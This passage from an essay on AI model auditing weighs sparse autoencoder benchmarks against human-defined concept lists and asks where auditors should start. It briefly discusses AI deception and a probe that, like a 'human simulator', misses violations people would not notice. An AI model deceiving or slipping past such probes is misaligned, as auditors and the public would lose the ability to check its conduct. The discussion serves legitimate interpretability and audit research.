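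In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six common tests of feature quality and advised against using two, which in some settings gave an autoencoder a worse score the longer it trained. The most reliable test was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 labelled tasks. The best available substitute for an oracle is therefore a large collection of concepts that people have defined. Chanin could not use known features to check the usual test of feature labels, because his known features were artificial and had no meaning in words.

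An advocate of extraction can reply that testing the model's behaviour provides some of the missing answers. If a feature predicts refusals and suppressing it stops them, the feature is useful even if another autoencoder would divide the activations differently. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest repeating such experiments with partly random features to see whether those work equally well.

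Experiments of this kind cannot establish that a feature is important. A feature that shortens replies may have a large and predictable effect but be irrelevant to safety. People have to decide which effects matter, using human concepts of harm or dishonesty. Extracted features can reveal what a human-supplied list of concepts leaves out, but auditors need further evidence to know when a feature has done this.

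### The argument for starting from human concepts

The opposing argument begins with what an audit is for:

1. An audit should show whether a model meets a public standard, such as a law or a company's published policy.
2. Public standards use human concepts.
3. A finding about a feature shows whether a model meets a standard only after somebody connects the feature to those concepts.
4. Therefore, auditors should start from human concepts.

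Some auditors look for problems that no existing standard covers, and people often write standards only after somebody has noticed a new kind of harm. These auditors still have to explain why what they found is harmful. That is a good reason to report the finding in human terms, but it does not require auditors to have had those terms before they looked.

Public standards can also be bad. Doug Lenat, another participant in the 2018 meeting, had served on international standards committees for rules and ontologies around 2009. He recalled that members either settled for the little they could all agree on or gave in to whoever was most persistent. A committee defining AI deception might do no better. But people can read a bad public definition and campaign to change it, which they cannot do with a feature label that only the auditors have seen.

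Connecting features to human concepts also does not guarantee a valid test. A probe for a carefully worded legal concept could still behave like the human simulator and miss violations that people would not notice. Outsiders who checked the probe might miss them too.

Both arguments also lack a premise that would show where auditors should *start*. The argument for features shows at most that a list of human concepts is not enough, and the argument for human concepts shows that auditors eventually need them. A food laboratory, for example, may have to report results against legal limits for named contaminants, but it can scan for unfamiliar substances before or after measuring those.

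Whether auditors start with a list of human-supplied concepts or with the model's own features matters mainly when time and money are short. Those who start with the list may stop once the model passes every test, while those who start with features may spend their budget on thousands of them before checking an obvious legal requirement. The second mistake is probably worse if the task is to certify that a model meets a known requirement. Auditors have more reason to start with features after an incident that nobody can explain.
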